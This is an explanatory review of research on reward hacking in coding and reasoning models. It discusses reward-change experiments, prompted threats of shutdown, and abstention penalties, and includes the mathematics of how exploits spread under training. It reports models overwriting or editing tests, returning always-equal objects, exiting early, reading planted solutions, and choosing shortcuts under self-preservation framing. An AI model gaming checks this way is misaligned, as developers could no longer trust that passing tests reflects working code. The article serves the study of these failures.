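# Do reinforcement-learned failures follow incentives? Varying training rewards versus stakes stated in a prompt

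## What does it mean for a trained failure to follow incentives?

Reinforcement learning trains an AI model by scoring its outputs and adjusting the model to make high-scoring outputs more likely. Developers use it for language models that write code because a computer can do the scoring by running the model's program against a set of tests and rewarding the model if the program passes. But *Coding or Cheating?* (2026) lists several known ways for a model to earn the reward without writing a working program, such as modifying or deleting the tests, or writing code that exits early with a success status.

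A model given a programming problem may have two ways to pass the tests. It can write a function that solves the problem, or it can write a few lines that replace the tests with ones that always succeed. *Mitigating Reward Hacking with RL Training Interventions* describes a training environment with this loophole, in which the small language model Qwen3-4B came to game the reward. If such a model overwrites the tests in most of its answers by the end of training, it may do so because overwriting was rewarded. Or training may have damaged something, so that the model would now produce the same useless code regardless of the reward.

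One way to test whether a failure follows incentives is to change its reward. If the model follows incentives, it should overwrite more often when overwriting is rewarded twice as much as an honest solution, less often when it is rewarded half as much, and not at all when it earns no reward.

The *policy* is the model viewed as a rule that assigns a probability to each possible output. An *exploit* is an output that earns training reward without doing the intended task, and the *exploit rate* is the share of a model's outputs that are exploits. *Reward hacking* means earning reward through exploits.

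*Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (Skalse, Howe and colleagues, 2022) formalizes the idea. It compares the proxy reward, which training uses, with the true reward, which captures what the designer wants. The pair is "hackable" if switching from one policy to another can raise the proxy reward while lowering the true reward. In the paper's example, a robot should clean three rooms, each worth 1 to the owner, but it earns reward only for the attic. Cleaning only the attic scores 1 on the proxy and is worth 1 to the owner, while cleaning the other two rooms scores 0 and is worth 2. In the coding case, the proxy is whether the tests report a pass, and the true reward is whether the program works.

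### How reinforcement learning uses a score

Training runs in a loop. The model receives a problem and writes an answer, choosing its words partly at random, so several attempts at the same problem differ. A grader scores each attempt, often with just 1 for a pass and 0 for a fail. Then an algorithm slightly changes the model's weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour, and the loop starts again.

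In his textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Lambert describes the change to the weights as the direction that makes a given output more likely, multiplied by a number for how good that output was. A positive number makes the output more likely, and a negative number makes it less likely. The reward affects the model only by setting the sign and size of this change.

The number is usually an *advantage*: how much better an output scored than the outputs it competes with. Group relative policy optimization, or GRPO, the algorithm behind the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 and much work since, gets it by sampling a group of answers to one problem and comparing each score with the group's average. (It also divides by the spread of the scores, which rescales the pushes within a group but flips none of them.)

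Here is an invented example of how this affects an exploit. The model makes eight attempts at a problem. Two solve it and get a reward of 1 each, five fail and get 0, and one overwrites the tests. The table gives the reward for each kind of attempt minus the group average, for four different rewards for overwriting.

| Reward for overwriting | Group average | Overwriting | Solving | Failing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
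| 2 | 0.50 | +1.50 | +0.50 | −0.50 |
| 1 | 0.38 | +0.63 | +0.63 | −0.38 |
| 0.5 | 0.31 | +0.19 | +0.69 | −0.31 |
| 0 | 0.25 | −0.25 | +0.75 | −0.25 |

When the exploit and the honest solution earn the same reward, training reinforces them equally. *Verifier Errors in RLVR* (2026) makes the same point about whole policies: expected reward depends on how often the grader accepts the model's answers in total, regardless of how many of those are correct and how many are hacks. Training can also reinforce an exploit that earns less than the honest solution. In the half-reward row, it reinforces overwriting because most of the other attempts earned nothing. Predicting how fast an exploit should spread at each reward level takes more theory than this.

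Many training runs also include a *KL penalty*, which penalizes the policy for moving its probabilities away from those of a reference model, normally a frozen copy of the starting model. It is meant to stop the model from drifting into nonsense that happens to score well. In *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Lambert describes it as the most popular safeguard of its kind in training on human preferences as of 2026, but notes that many adaptations for reasoning models turn it off entirely. According to the supplement to *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning* (2025), DeepSeek kept the penalty but periodically replaced the reference with the latest version of the model, so the penalty applied only to recent drift. If the starting model almost never produced an exploit, a penalty tied to that model holds the exploit rate down regardless of how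 much reward the exploit receives.

### Two places to change the payoff

A *training-side manipulation* changes the training reward for overwriting. Developers do this routinely, though usually to fix a problem rather than to run an experiment. During early work on *Maco-RL* (2026), a project to train agents on a mixture of tasks, the developers found models collecting reward by copying reference solutions left in the environment. On one task, a model used a version-control command to look up the official fix and then applied it. The developers deleted the leaked solutions. They also isolated the protected test files and restored them before scoring. This moved overwriting to the bottom row of the table, since a model could still tamper with the tests but gained nothing by it.

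The model doesn't need to be told about such a change. Training uses the reward to update the model's weights after the model produces an output, and this would work the same way if no prompt ever mentioned scoring.

The other place to put an incentive is the prompt. A researcher tells a trained model, whose weights no longer change, that a correct answer earns a tip or that cheating leads to shutdown. These are *prompted stakes*. *Artificial Effort* (2026) includes a design that crosses a verbal offer of money with an instruction to take on a human persona, because a model trained on human writing might have learned to respond to pay as people do. *Do LLMs Know They Are Being Tested?* (2025) gave GPT-OSS-20B the same maths problems under two framings, one praising caution and the other praising confident, concise answers. The model hedged in 12.5 to 17% of its answers under the first framing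 and about 4% under the second. Its accuracy was the same under both framings at the medium reasoning setting. At the high setting it was 79% under the first and 67% under the second, a difference of only three answers with 24 runs per condition.

Stakes stated in a prompt are easy to vary, even for models that only their developer can train. But the promised reward never arrives, and the model isn't updated after it answers. A sentence offering a tip changes the output only as far as earlier training has made the model sensitive to such sentences. A model could have learned to overwrite tests only because training rewarded it, and still do it when a prompt announces a fine.

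### Present, revealed and pursued

"The model had an incentive to cheat" can mean several things. *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift* (Krueger, Maharaj and Leike, 2020) distinguishes these meanings for recommendation systems. For example, a news feed designed to predict clicks can do better by predicting well or by driving away the readers who are hard to predict. The paper's vocabulary also applies fairly easily to code.

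An incentive for a behaviour is *present* to the extent that the behaviour would raise performance, and otherwise *absent*. For example, the incentive to overwrite tests is present if the overwritten tests count towards the score, and absent if the developer restores the originals before scoring. The environment and the grader determine whether an incentive is present, even before any model has trained there.

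An incentive is *revealed* to a learner if that learner, given enough capacity and training, would come to perform the behaviour more often than chance. Otherwise it is *hidden*. Suppose the overwritten tests stayed in place and made the *next* problem easier to pass, but training credited each answer only with its own score. Overwriting would raise total reward, so the incentive would be present, but it would be hidden because the learner could not connect the gain to its cause. In the ordinary case, where overwriting raises the reward for the same attempt, GRPO reveals the incentive. Revealing an incentive in this sense depends on whether the learning algorithm can pick up the connection between behaviour and reward, not on whether a prompt describes the incentive to the model.

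Finally, a learner *pursues* an incentive if it performs the behaviour and *eschews* it if it does not. A coding model might eschew a revealed incentive to overwrite a test because it never happened to try, or because the run ended too soon.

That last possibility makes experiments hard to interpret, because a model that does not cheat may be facing a hidden incentive or may just not have learned to cheat yet. To address this, Krueger and colleagues built "unit tests", environments so simple that a learner will almost certainly pursue any incentive its algorithm reveals. In one test, an agent with a single adjustable number plays a prisoner's dilemma against its own past self. Cooperating lowers the current reward by half a point and raises the next one by a full point. The designers wanted a short-sighted agent, so they used a learning rule that counts only the current reward, and the agent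 learned to defect, as intended. Then they added an outer loop that trained many agents in parallel and periodically overwrote the worst performers with copies of the best. With this loop added, the agents often cooperated, even though the rewards had not changed.

The learning algorithm determines which payoffs can have an effect, so two runs with different rewards are comparable only if the algorithm stays the same. Krueger and colleagues also varied the payoff, making cooperation costly, neutral or profitable in the short run, to distinguish a systematic pull towards cooperation from noise in learning. They warn in a footnote that removing an incentive does not prohibit the behaviour, which may still occur incidentally. So if a model overwrites a few tests in a run where overwriting earns nothing, that does not refute an explanation by incentives.

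### What a change of payoff can diagnose

Whether a failure follows incentives affects how to fix it. If a model overwrites tests because doing so is rewarded, the fault lies in the grader, and a developer should look there for other holes. If the model is malfunctioning, patching the grader will not help much. A behaviour that reward selected should become more common when the reward increases and fade when it is removed, while the frequency of a malfunction should not depend on the reward.

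In practice the contrast is a little less clear. Reinforcement acts on anything a model does only some of the time, so even a random slip will become rarer once it reduces reward. It is more informative to compare runs from the same starting model, with and without the incentive. If the failure develops in both, the incentive did not cause it.

Beigi, Jin and Huang (2026), in *Proxy Reward Internalization and Mechanistic Exploitation*, changed the reward partway through training. They trained a coding model, Qwen2.5-Coder-14B-Instruct, on competition problems, using a test program with three holes. The model could return an object that counts as equal to everything, quit before the tests finished, or tamper with the test program's configuration file. Around step 180, with the exploit rate at 40% and rising, they copied the model and continued training the copies under different rewards, without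 telling the model. In the copies with two holes patched, the remaining hole accounted for 85 to 91% of exploits sixty steps later. In a copy switched to a complete set of tests, the exploit rate fell from 40% to 6% within 20 steps.

That is hard to explain as a malfunction. One copy, which was trained on random rewards, fits the incentive explanation less well. Its exploits earned the same on average as everything else, so selection by reward should not have reduced them, yet their rate was only 4 to 7%. Training on random rewards evidently reduced exploits for some reason other than what they earned, so a falling exploit rate is weaker evidence of following incentives than it looks. The shift towards whichever exploit still earned reward is better evidence, because it is hard to see how general disruption would steer a model to that one.

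An exploit rate that tracks the exploit's reward during training doesn't establish whether the model is reward-seeking. A reward-seeking model chooses its outputs according to what it believes the grader rewards. Skalse and colleagues use "optimizing a reward" to mean a search process, such as gradient descent, that tends to move towards policies with higher reward, and this search happens in the training algorithm. A model with no notion of a grader or a score would produce much the same curve if it simply tended to write always-equal objects whenever it saw a programming problem, because training would strengthen that tendency while it was rewarded and weaken it once it wasn't.

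## Do models respond to a stated payoff as they do to a trained one?

Beigi, Jin and Huang changed the reward for cheating during training without telling the model. Stating stakes in a prompt tells the model about a payoff but leaves the training reward unchanged. A model that cheats because of the payoff it expects should respond to stated stakes much as it does to training rewards, while cheating that is a trained habit may not change at all.

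### Threats over an impossible test

In *Pressure, Context, and Machine Self-Control*, Ozer and Nti (2026) preregistered their hypotheses and analysis plan for an experiment of this kind. They wrote 20 small Python tasks, each with a written specification and five tests, one of which contradicted the specification. In the palindrome task, for example, the function should ignore case and punctuation, but one test passes only if it rejects "A man, a plan, a canal: Panama". A program that follows the specification therefore fails that test. They instructed the agent to follow the specification and not to change the test file, and told it that the task counts as accepted when all tests pass. They counted it as cheating if the agent edited the tests or wrote a program that passed the faulty one.

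Five models attempted every task under no pressure, after a history of repeated failure, and under a threat of shutdown. Half of the 600 episodes also included a note that a human auditor would review each file change. Claude Opus 5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5.5 never cheated. GPT-5.6 Sol cheated in 86% of its episodes, Qwen3.7-Plus in 69% and DeepSeek V4 Pro in 65%.

Pressure made less difference than the choice of model. With both kinds of pressure pooled, the odds of cheating were 1.76 times what they were without pressure (95% confidence interval 1.01 to 3.07, p = 0.046). After Ozer and Nti corrected for the four hypotheses they had registered, the p-value rose to 0.093, so the effect is not established. With the auditor note, the odds were 0.60 times what they were without it, which missed significance by the same margin. These effects are harder to measure in models at the extremes. Threats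 cannot raise a cheating rate that is already 100%, and Gemini 3.6 Flash, which the researchers added later, cheated in all 120 of its episodes.

In an unplanned analysis, the researchers then looked at the two kinds of pressure separately. Among the three registered models that cheated, a history of failure and criticism raised the rate from 68% to 86%, while the shutdown threat left it almost unchanged at 67%. This is an odd pattern for models that weigh consequences, because only the threat attaches a penalty to failing the tests. Ozer and Nti suggest that models take a threat of replacement as a sign that they are being evaluated, and repeated criticism as an ordinary situation at work.

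On another reading, the criticism does change the payoff, because a model that hears of repeated failures may expect less from honest work. That would widen the *payoff gap*, the reward for the exploit minus the reward the model can expect from honest attempts. But the agents could run the tests themselves and find that no honest program would pass, so news of past failures added little.

Clarifying the instructions did stop the cheating. In a follow-up that was also unplanned, the instructions gave the specification priority over any test that contradicted it. They told the agent to leave such a test failing and explain the conflict, and said that reporting a conflict was an acceptable outcome. Seven models ran 280 episodes under these instructions, and none cheated. Without the clarification, the five models with a record of cheating had cheated in 88% of the matching episodes.

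So the models could behave honestly, and most of the cheating depended on an instruction that gave two goals without ranking them. Yet in 97% of all cheating episodes, the agents recognized in their reasoning that the test and the specification conflicted. The clarification both settled what the task was and told the agents that honesty would be acceptable. That assurance improves the payoff for honest work, so the result does not cleanly separate following instructions from following incentives.

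Threats had more effect on what the models said they would do. In another part of the study, Ozer and Nti gave seven models workplace dilemmas with an honest option and a shortcut. When the models answered as themselves, they chose the shortcut once in 700 answers. When the prompt asked them to take on human impulses, including a drive for self-preservation, they chose it 64 times in 700, and DeepSeek's rate rose from 25% without pressure to 65% under a threat of shutdown. GPT-5.6 Sol never chose the shortcut in 200 dilemmas but cheated in most of its coding episodes.

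The effect of a remark in a prompt also depends on where it appears in the conversation. The researchers gave the models a standard questionnaire of 27 choices between a smaller sum now and a larger one later, with no real money at stake. A remark about being under pressure made the models discount future money 2.8 times as steeply in a fresh conversation, and 12.6 times as steeply when it followed a first round of the same questions. Repeating the questions with a new remark probably signals that the user wants different answers. An apparent response to stakes stated in a prompt may be partly a response to that signal.

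### Promises, rules and resources

Most of these stakes are threats, and no condition in the coding study promised the agent anything for passing. Roth, Samanta and colleagues (2026) included a promise of reward in *Hack-Verifiable Environments*. They gave models text versions of Wordle, Tower of Hanoi and the 15-Puzzle, and a mock file system containing the solution and the game's buggy source code. Software recorded whether a model read the solution or exploited the bug. In one set of prompts, the researchers told the model to win. In another, they told it that it would be rewarded for winning and punished for losing, and in a third, that its existence depended on winning and it would be replaced if it failed.

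The stakes had only a marginal effect across the five models, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro cheated less when the stakes were higher. Each model played just 30 games under each set of prompts, so the experiment could miss a shift of about ten points. But it did detect that cheating increased with difficulty for most models and games, and that all five models cheated less when the prompt explicitly forbade hacking, though the rate did not fall to zero.

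A rule had a weaker effect in *BAITBENCH* (Prasad, Anto and colleagues, 2026), where agents built prediction models on data with a planted shortcut. In one task, the same users appeared in the training data and the public test data, so an agent could look up a user's typical value instead of predicting it. This raises the public score but doesn't work for new users. Across seven agents, a warning against such shortcuts lowered the cheating rate from 60.2% to 54.0%. Much of the drop came from GPT-5.4, whose rate fell from 62% to 38%, while DeepSeek V4 Pro's rose from 51% to 59%. The experiment varied a rule, not the stakes, so it is evidence about how far a prompt can restrain cheating, but not about whether models respond to payoffs.

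A couple of sentences ended cheating in the impossible coding tasks, but a warning barely reduced it in *BAITBENCH*. One likely reason is that Ozer and Nti addressed the exact conflict and gave the agent an acceptable way to handle it. The agents in *BAITBENCH* still had to raise the public score, and the warning conflicted with that task without replacing it.

*Incentive-Responsive Agents* (Su, 2026) found that, over 240 runs with two models, incentive language in the prompt had no detectable effect on success at tasks that a program could check (p = 0.62). A policy that changed the resources available to the agent, by contrast, raised success on the hardest group of tasks from 60% to 100%. However, a stated incentive can't give a model an ability it lacks, so success is a poor measure of whether the model responded to the incentive.

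### One payoff, stated and trained

None of these researchers also trained a model on the payoff they described. *Honesty over Accuracy* (Mohamadi, Wang and Li, 2025) comes closest to a paired test, but it studies a less serious failure than cheating, which is giving a wrong answer instead of admitting ignorance. Under the usual pass-or-fail reward, a wrong guess scores no lower than "I don't know" and a lucky one earns a point, so training favours always guessing.

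The Reinforced Hesitation method changes the payoff so that a correct answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0, and a wrong answer loses λ points. The penalty λ can be set in a training reward or stated in a prompt, so the effects of the two can be compared.

It also gives a standard for how a model ought to respond. Suppose the model has an answer that is correct with probability p. The expected score for giving it is

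p × 1 − (1 − p) × λ = (1 + λ)p − λ.

Abstaining earns 0, so answering is better when (1 + λ)p is greater than λ, or when p is greater than λ/(1 + λ). The model should therefore answer only when the odds of being correct are better than λ to 1. The table gives this threshold for three penalties, along with the expected score for an answer at 95% confidence.

| Penalty λ | Answer only if confidence exceeds | Expected score for answering at 95% confidence |
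|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50.0% | +0.90 |
| 10 | 90.9% | +0.45 |
| 100 | 99.0% | −4.05 |

A model should still give an answer it is 95% confident in at λ = 10, but not at λ = 100. An unchanged answer therefore doesn't always mean that the model ignored the penalty.

### Eleven models read about the penalty

In the prompt arm, Mohamadi and colleagues tested 11 models, including GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Pro, DeepSeek-R1 and Kimi K2. The questions came from GSM8K (school maths), MedQA (medical exams) and GPQA (graduate-level science). Every prompt included "I don't know" as an answer option. In four of the five conditions, the researchers also stated the scoring rule, with λ set to 1, 5, 25 or 100, and asked the model to maximize its expected reward.

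On GSM8K the models almost never abstained, and their error rates stayed about the same from λ = 1 to λ = 100. On MedQA they never abstained in about 70,000 answers across all conditions, and their error rates ranged from 6% to 36%. GPQA used the same multiple-choice format, but there GPT-4o raised its abstention rate from 4.9% without a penalty to 20.8% at λ = 100, and DeepSeek-V3 went from 1.6% to 10.9%.

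Some models understood the rule but failed to act on it. DeepSeek-V3 received a salary problem that lacked a necessary figure, with a stated penalty of 5 points. Its reasoning noted the ambiguity, mentioned the penalty, and concluded that "I don't know" was the safest reply, but it then submitted a wrong number. DeepSeek-R1 reasoned similarly about another problem, at λ = 25, and abstained.

### Small models train under the penalty

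In the training arm, Mohamadi and colleagues first trained Qwen3-1.7B, a small open model, on Knights and Knaves puzzles, in which every character either always tells the truth or always lies. They trained separate copies with the penalty λ set to 0, 1, 2, 5, 10 and 20. The prompt allowed the model to abstain but did not mention the penalty, so λ could affect the model only through the reward.

With λ = 0, the model learned to answer every puzzle and got about 15% wrong. With λ at 1, 2 or 5, errors fell below 2% according to the paper's main account, although its sampled results for λ = 1 (77.5% correct, 19.5% "I don't know") leave 3% wrong. These models abstained on roughly 5 to 10% of easy puzzles and 60 to 95% of hard ones. At λ = 10, errors fell below 1%. Around step 80 of that run, the model abstained on 97% of easy puzzles. By step 300 it abstained on only 10% of them, but still on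 nearly all the hard ones. A model that had simply lost the ability to solve puzzles would be unlikely to recover only on the easy ones.

At λ = 20 the model collapsed into abstaining on every puzzle. This moved its behaviour in the direction the payoff favours, but it wasn't the best policy. The copy trained at λ = 10 averages 0.56 points per puzzle when scored with a penalty of 20, against 0 for universal abstention. Training probably got stuck there because it used a variant of GRPO. Once every attempt at a puzzle is "I don't know", none has an advantage over the others, and nothing pushes the model back towards answering. Penalties were also heavy early in training, when about 90% of attempts at hard puzzles ran past the length limit and were each penalised by half of λ.

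Qwen3.5-4B, trained on the two hardest levels of the MATH competition problems, gave a smoother result. The table shows outcomes on 2,538 problems, with 16 attempts at each.

| Training penalty λ | Confidence threshold | Correct | Wrong | "I don't know" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 88.5% | 11.4% | 0.1% |
| 1 | 50% | 87.6% | 6.3% | 6.1% |
| 2 | 67% | 85.8% | 6.1% | 8.2% |
| 5 | 83% | 81.8% | 5.2% | 13.0% |
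| 10 | 91% | 62.9% | 2.8% | 34.4% |

Nearly half of the errors disappeared as soon as a wrong answer cost anything at all. From λ = 1 to λ = 5 the error rate hardly moved, and it halved again at λ = 10. So the failure does follow the payoff, but not in proportion to it. (Other groups have varied the reward for abstaining instead, which poses the same decision in different units.)

The models also abstained on problems where it made sense to do so. Mohamadi and colleagues took the 154 problems on which the λ = 1 model usually abstained and found that the λ = 0 model got them right 34% of the time, compared with 88% overall. Because 34% is below the 50% threshold for λ = 1, abstaining on these problems was the better choice. On the problems that the λ = 10 model avoided, the λ = 0 model was right 75% of the time, which is also below the threshold for λ = 10.

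In a third set of runs, on medical questions, Qwen3-1.7B abstained on 99.6% of questions after training at λ = 10. This was reasonable, because the threshold for answering is 91% and even the most selective of the other medical models was right on only 87% of the questions it answered. Unlike the puzzle model at λ = 20, which also abstained on nearly every question, the medical model probably had nothing to gain by answering. Abstention rates alone would not show this difference.

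### A model learns with the penalty in view

The MATH and medical prompts stated the penalty, but each model saw only one value, so it did not need to learn to read the number. To test whether a model can learn this, Mohamadi and colleagues trained another copy of Qwen3.5-4B on MATH, with the penalty λ drawn at random from 0, 1, 2, 5 and 10 for each problem. They used the same value in the prompt and the reward, so the stated payoff was true here.

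The model abstained more often each time the penalty stated in the prompt rose. But its abstention rate varied by only 8 percentage points across the full range of penalties, compared with 34 points across the separately trained models.

Mohamadi and colleagues explain this by considering a model that ignores the penalty λ stated in the prompt. On average, it gains one point for each correct answer and loses 3.6 points, the mean of the five penalties, for each wrong one. Training it on random penalties therefore amounts to training it on a fixed penalty of 3.6. The resulting policy is decent and easy to find, and using λ increases the reward only by the amount it improves on that policy. A model they trained at a fixed 3.6 scored slightly better than the one given the changing penalty.

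Their scores for the separate models give a rough estimate of the size of that improvement. Always using the model matched to the current penalty would average 0.68 points per problem over the five penalties, compared with 0.65 for using the λ = 2 model throughout. Reading the number could therefore add only about 0.03 points per problem, and we would expect roughly this weak a response to such a weak incentive. The experiment doesn't show that models can't learn to follow a displayed payoff. *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* (Terven, Córdova-Esparza and colleagues, 2026) also put a confidence threshold in the prompt while training Qwen3-14B, but its reinforcement-learning comparisons were inconclusive.

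### Can a prompt override training?

Mohamadi and colleagues conclude from the prompt arm that "prompts cannot override training that rewards any answer over no answer". The two arms alone do not support that conclusion, because a difference between them could come from the models used. The 11 models given penalties in a prompt were mostly large commercial or open systems, while the models trained under penalties were small Qwen models.

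The paper's best evidence that stating a payoff and training on it have different effects is in an appendix. Before any penalty training, the medical version of Qwen3-1.7B abstained on 6.6% of questions when the prompt gave a penalty of 1, and on 5.9% when it gave a penalty of 5. Copies of the same model trained with those penalties abstained on about 46% and 93%, respectively. The prompt stated the penalty in every case, but only the trained copies had been penalized for errors during training.

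It is also an example of a failure that changes with the reward in training but not with the stakes stated in a prompt. So if a failure stays the same when the stated payoff changes, that is poor evidence that reward did not produce it.

A confident model may also be right to answer. Without a penalty, accuracy on GSM8K ranged from 85 to 96%. At 96% accuracy, answering every question scores better than abstaining until the penalty λ reaches 24, and at 85% until λ is nearly 6. The flat line on GSM8K is therefore close to what a good decision-maker would produce at λ = 1, but not at λ = 100. At that penalty, even the 96% model would lose about 3 points per question by always answering, while abstaining would lose none. GPQA is a better test because no model was right more than 74% of the time. GPT-4o answered less often there as the penalty rose, but still far too often.

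The remaining explanation is overconfidence. A model that wrongly puts its chance of being correct at 99.5% on every question should answer all of them at λ = 100, which looks the same as ignoring the penalty. *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance* (Moon, 2026) separates the two explanations by giving the model the probability. Each prompt contained the model's own earlier answer, the chance that this answer was correct, the scoring rule, and a choice between submitting the answer and abstaining. A model that follows the scoring rule but is overconfident should do well here, since it no longer has to judge its own answer.

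Moon tested 12 versions of open models with 3 to 8 billion parameters, using thresholds of 50%, 75% and 90%. (In the notation above, 50% and 90% correspond to λ = 1 and λ = 9.) The models averaged 0.037 on a scale where 1 means following the rule exactly and 0 means ignoring the threshold. The scale is strict, since a model that shifted gradually around the right threshold could score as low as 0.22, but 0.037 is still far below that. Overconfidence can't be the whole explanation for these models, because they did not apply the threshold even to a probability that somebody else had worked out.

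But the same models responded strongly to a different line in the prompt. When Moon told them to reply with only an answer or with "I abstain", the average abstention rate at the 75% threshold rose from 20% to 91%. With that line in place, raising the threshold from 50% to 90% changed abstention by less than one point, and in the wrong direction. The clarification in the impossible coding tasks had a similarly strong effect. In these experiments, prompts could override training by changing what the model took its task to be, but they did little to convey how much an outcome was worth.

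The paper's evidence for the cause is also weaker than its evidence for the behaviour. Mohamadi and colleagues attribute the flat response to earlier training that rewarded answers and never rewarded abstaining. That is plausible, and they cite work in which such training made models worse at abstaining, but the prompt arm did not compare the same large models before and after that training. Models may also abstain less because people rarely decline to answer in human text, or because of training for helpfulness.

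Some larger models respond to a stated payoff. Moon describes a case study by Kalai and colleagues (2026) in which four frontier models abstained more as the stated threshold rose. At thresholds of 75% and 90%, all four still scored worse than a model that always abstains. Moon also cites a 2025 experiment by Wu and colleagues in which frontier models refused more often as the penalty grew. Those models fell short of the best strategy, but they chose better when the task was split into separate steps for answering the question, estimating confidence, and then calculating the expected score. This suggests that the problem was more difficulty combining the steps than indifference to the payoff.

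The 11 models that Mohamadi and colleagues tested in their prompt arm are no longer at the frontier in late 2026, and the small models that Moon tested never were. If stronger models get better at this calculation, their failures may start to vary with the stakes stated in a prompt, whether or not training rewards produced those failures.

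## Should an exploit spread in proportion to the reward it earns?

Mohamadi and colleagues found that the error rate fell in uneven steps as the training penalty rose. This is consistent with the incentive explanation, because reinforcement learning theory almost never predicts that doubling an exploit's reward will make the exploit twice as common. Depending on the algorithm, doubling the reward can take an exploit from rare to nearly universal, or change nothing.

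### Two actions and one gap

In the simplest model, the policy exploits with probability p and makes an honest attempt with probability 1 − p. The exploit earns Δ more reward on average than an honest attempt. If overwriting the tests always earns a reward of 1 and honest attempts earn it 30% of the time, Δ is 0.7. The policy's average reward is the average honest reward plus pΔ.

The mathematics is easier with odds. The odds of the exploit are p/(1 − p), and the logarithm of the odds is called the *logit*. Policy-gradient methods, the family that includes GRPO, move the logit in proportion to how much a small increase in it would raise the average reward. That is Δ times the slope of p against the logit, and this slope is p(1 − p). So, up to a constant learning rate,

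speed of the logit = p(1 − p)Δ.

The factor p(1 − p) appears because the model learns only from its own attempts. If it exploits once in a thousand attempts (p = 0.001), training has very few exploits to reinforce. The factor is about 250 times as large at p = 0.5, which is why an exploit can stay rare for most of a run and then quickly become dominant.

The table below gives solutions to the equation for different gaps. In each, the exploit starts at 0.1%, and the learning rate is set so that an exploit with a gap of 1 reaches 50% at step 1,000.

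| Payoff gap Δ | Exploit rate at step 1,000 | At step 2,000 | At step 4,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | 0.07% | 0.05% | 0.03% |
| 0.5 | 0.2% | 50% | 99.9% |
| 1 | 50% | 99.9% | over 99.9% |
| 2 | 99.9% | over 99.9% | over 99.9% |

At step 1,000, doubling the gap Δ from 0.5 to 1 makes the exploit about 250 times as common, but doubling it again only doubles the rate. By step 4,000, the size of the gap makes no difference as long as it is positive. Doubling the gap halves the number of steps the exploit takes to reach 50%. The size of Δ therefore mainly affects how soon a run reaches its final state, which is determined by the sign of Δ.

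As the row for −0.5 shows, a rare exploit that loses reward fades very slowly, because the model seldom samples it and so has few chances to unlearn it. A few exploits should therefore remain late in a run.

*Rate or Fate?* (Rad, Filom and colleagues, 2026) derives an equation of this kind for GRPO and applies it to graders that make random mistakes. If a grader accepts 90% of correct programs and 30% of incorrect ones, incorrect programs earn 0.6 less on average, and the equation predicts that their share shrinks towards zero. More grading errors slow this down but don't change the outcome unless the grader accepts incorrect programs more often than correct ones, in which case the incorrect programs take over. The researchers tested this by training Qwen-2.5-3B to write Python under artificial grading errors. Accuracy on held-out problems rose when the grader accepted correct programs more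 often and fell when it accepted incorrect ones more often. This is good evidence that the sign of the reward gap determines the direction of change. The claim that the gap's size affects only speed is harder to check, because it concerns the end of training and these runs lasted for two passes through the data.

A policy can be trained to produce outcomes with probabilities proportional to their rewards, but the training method has to be designed for it. *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (Sinha, Elango and Liu, 2026) shows that training on average reward tends to concentrate probability on one outcome even when several earn the same reward. Outcomes that are already common get more reinforcement, which makes them more common still. The paper's fix divides each reward by how often its outcome occurs, so the policy can settle at probabilities proportional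 to the rewards. On a grid with four equally rewarding regions, ordinary GRPO put most of its probability on one region, while the modified version covered all four.

Overwriting a test often earns exactly the same reward as writing a working program. Suppose a model sometimes overwrites the test, sometimes solves the problem and sometimes fails. By Sinha and colleagues' argument, whichever of the two successful outputs starts out more common should become even more common relative to the other, even though both earn the same reward.

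Even that is only reliable if each output has its own adjustable number. In a neural network, outputs share weights, so reinforcing one changes the others. *Verifier Errors in RLVR* splits the growth of the exploit's share of accepted answers into two terms, hack bias and leakage. Hack bias is never negative and grows with the share of accepted answers that are already exploits. Leakage is positive, and speeds up the growth, if the weight change that favours correct answers over rejected ones favours exploits even more. It can also be negative and outweigh hack bias. An exploit that earns no more reward than a correct answer can therefore gain on it or lose to it, and the rewards alone don't determine which.

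### What a KL penalty changes

Without a penalty, the two-action model only ever heads for 0% or 100%. A KL penalty can hold it somewhere in between. Training then maximizes the average reward minus β times the policy's KL divergence, or distance, from the starting model. With two actions, the reward pulls the logit with a strength of Δ, and the penalty pulls it back with a strength of β times the distance it has travelled. The pulls balance when the logit has moved by Δ/β, which means that

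final odds of the exploit = starting odds × exp(Δ/β).

Take a starting model that exploits once in a thousand attempts, with β = 0.1.

| Payoff gap Δ | Starting odds multiplied by | Exploit rate of the best policy |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 7.4 | 0.7% |
| 0.5 | 148 | 13% |
| 0.69 | about 1,000 | 50% |
| 1 | about 22,000 | 96% |
| 2 | about 485 million | over 99.9% |

The curve is S-shaped. Raising the reward from 0.5 to 1 makes the exploit about seven times as common, but raising it from 1 to 2 adds only four percentage points. Plotting the logit against the reward gives a straight line, because every extra 0.1 of reward multiplies the odds by the same factor (here about 2.7). An experimenter testing this formula should therefore look at odds.

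*Exponential families from a single KL identity* (2026) traces the formula to work on control theory in the 2000s and notes that the literature on fine-tuning language models largely rediscovered it. In *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse* (2026), GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues identify two consequences. Small differences in reward become exponential differences in probability, so with a weak penalty the best policy may produce practically one output. Two outputs with equal rewards keep the ratio of probabilities they had in the starting model, however weak the penalty is. Under the best policy with a KL penalty, an exploit would therefore never become more likely relative to honest solutions that earn the same reward, though it might in ordinary training.

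Only the ratio Δ/β matters, and β is usually smaller than in this example, typically 0.001 to 0.05 for training on human preferences. At β = 0.01, the midpoint falls from 0.69 to 0.069, and an exploit that earns just 0.1 more than honest work should reach 96%. A sweep over rewards of 1, 2 and 4 would then show the exploit near 100% every time, with none of the curve's rise visible.

The formula also describes the best policy, but a given run may end long before reaching it, because training can't reinforce a rare exploit until the model has sampled it.

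### GRPO and the size of the gap

Most experiments in this field use GRPO, which complicates both predictions because it divides advantages by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. If every attempt earns one of two rewards, multiplying the difference between them by ten also multiplies the standard deviation by ten, so the advantages stay the same. *GDPO* (2026), a proposal for training on several rewards at once, gives an example in which a pair of attempts with rewards of 0 and 1 gets the same advantages as a pair with rewards of 0 and 2. Without the division, the advantages would be ±0.5 for the first pair and ±1 for the second.

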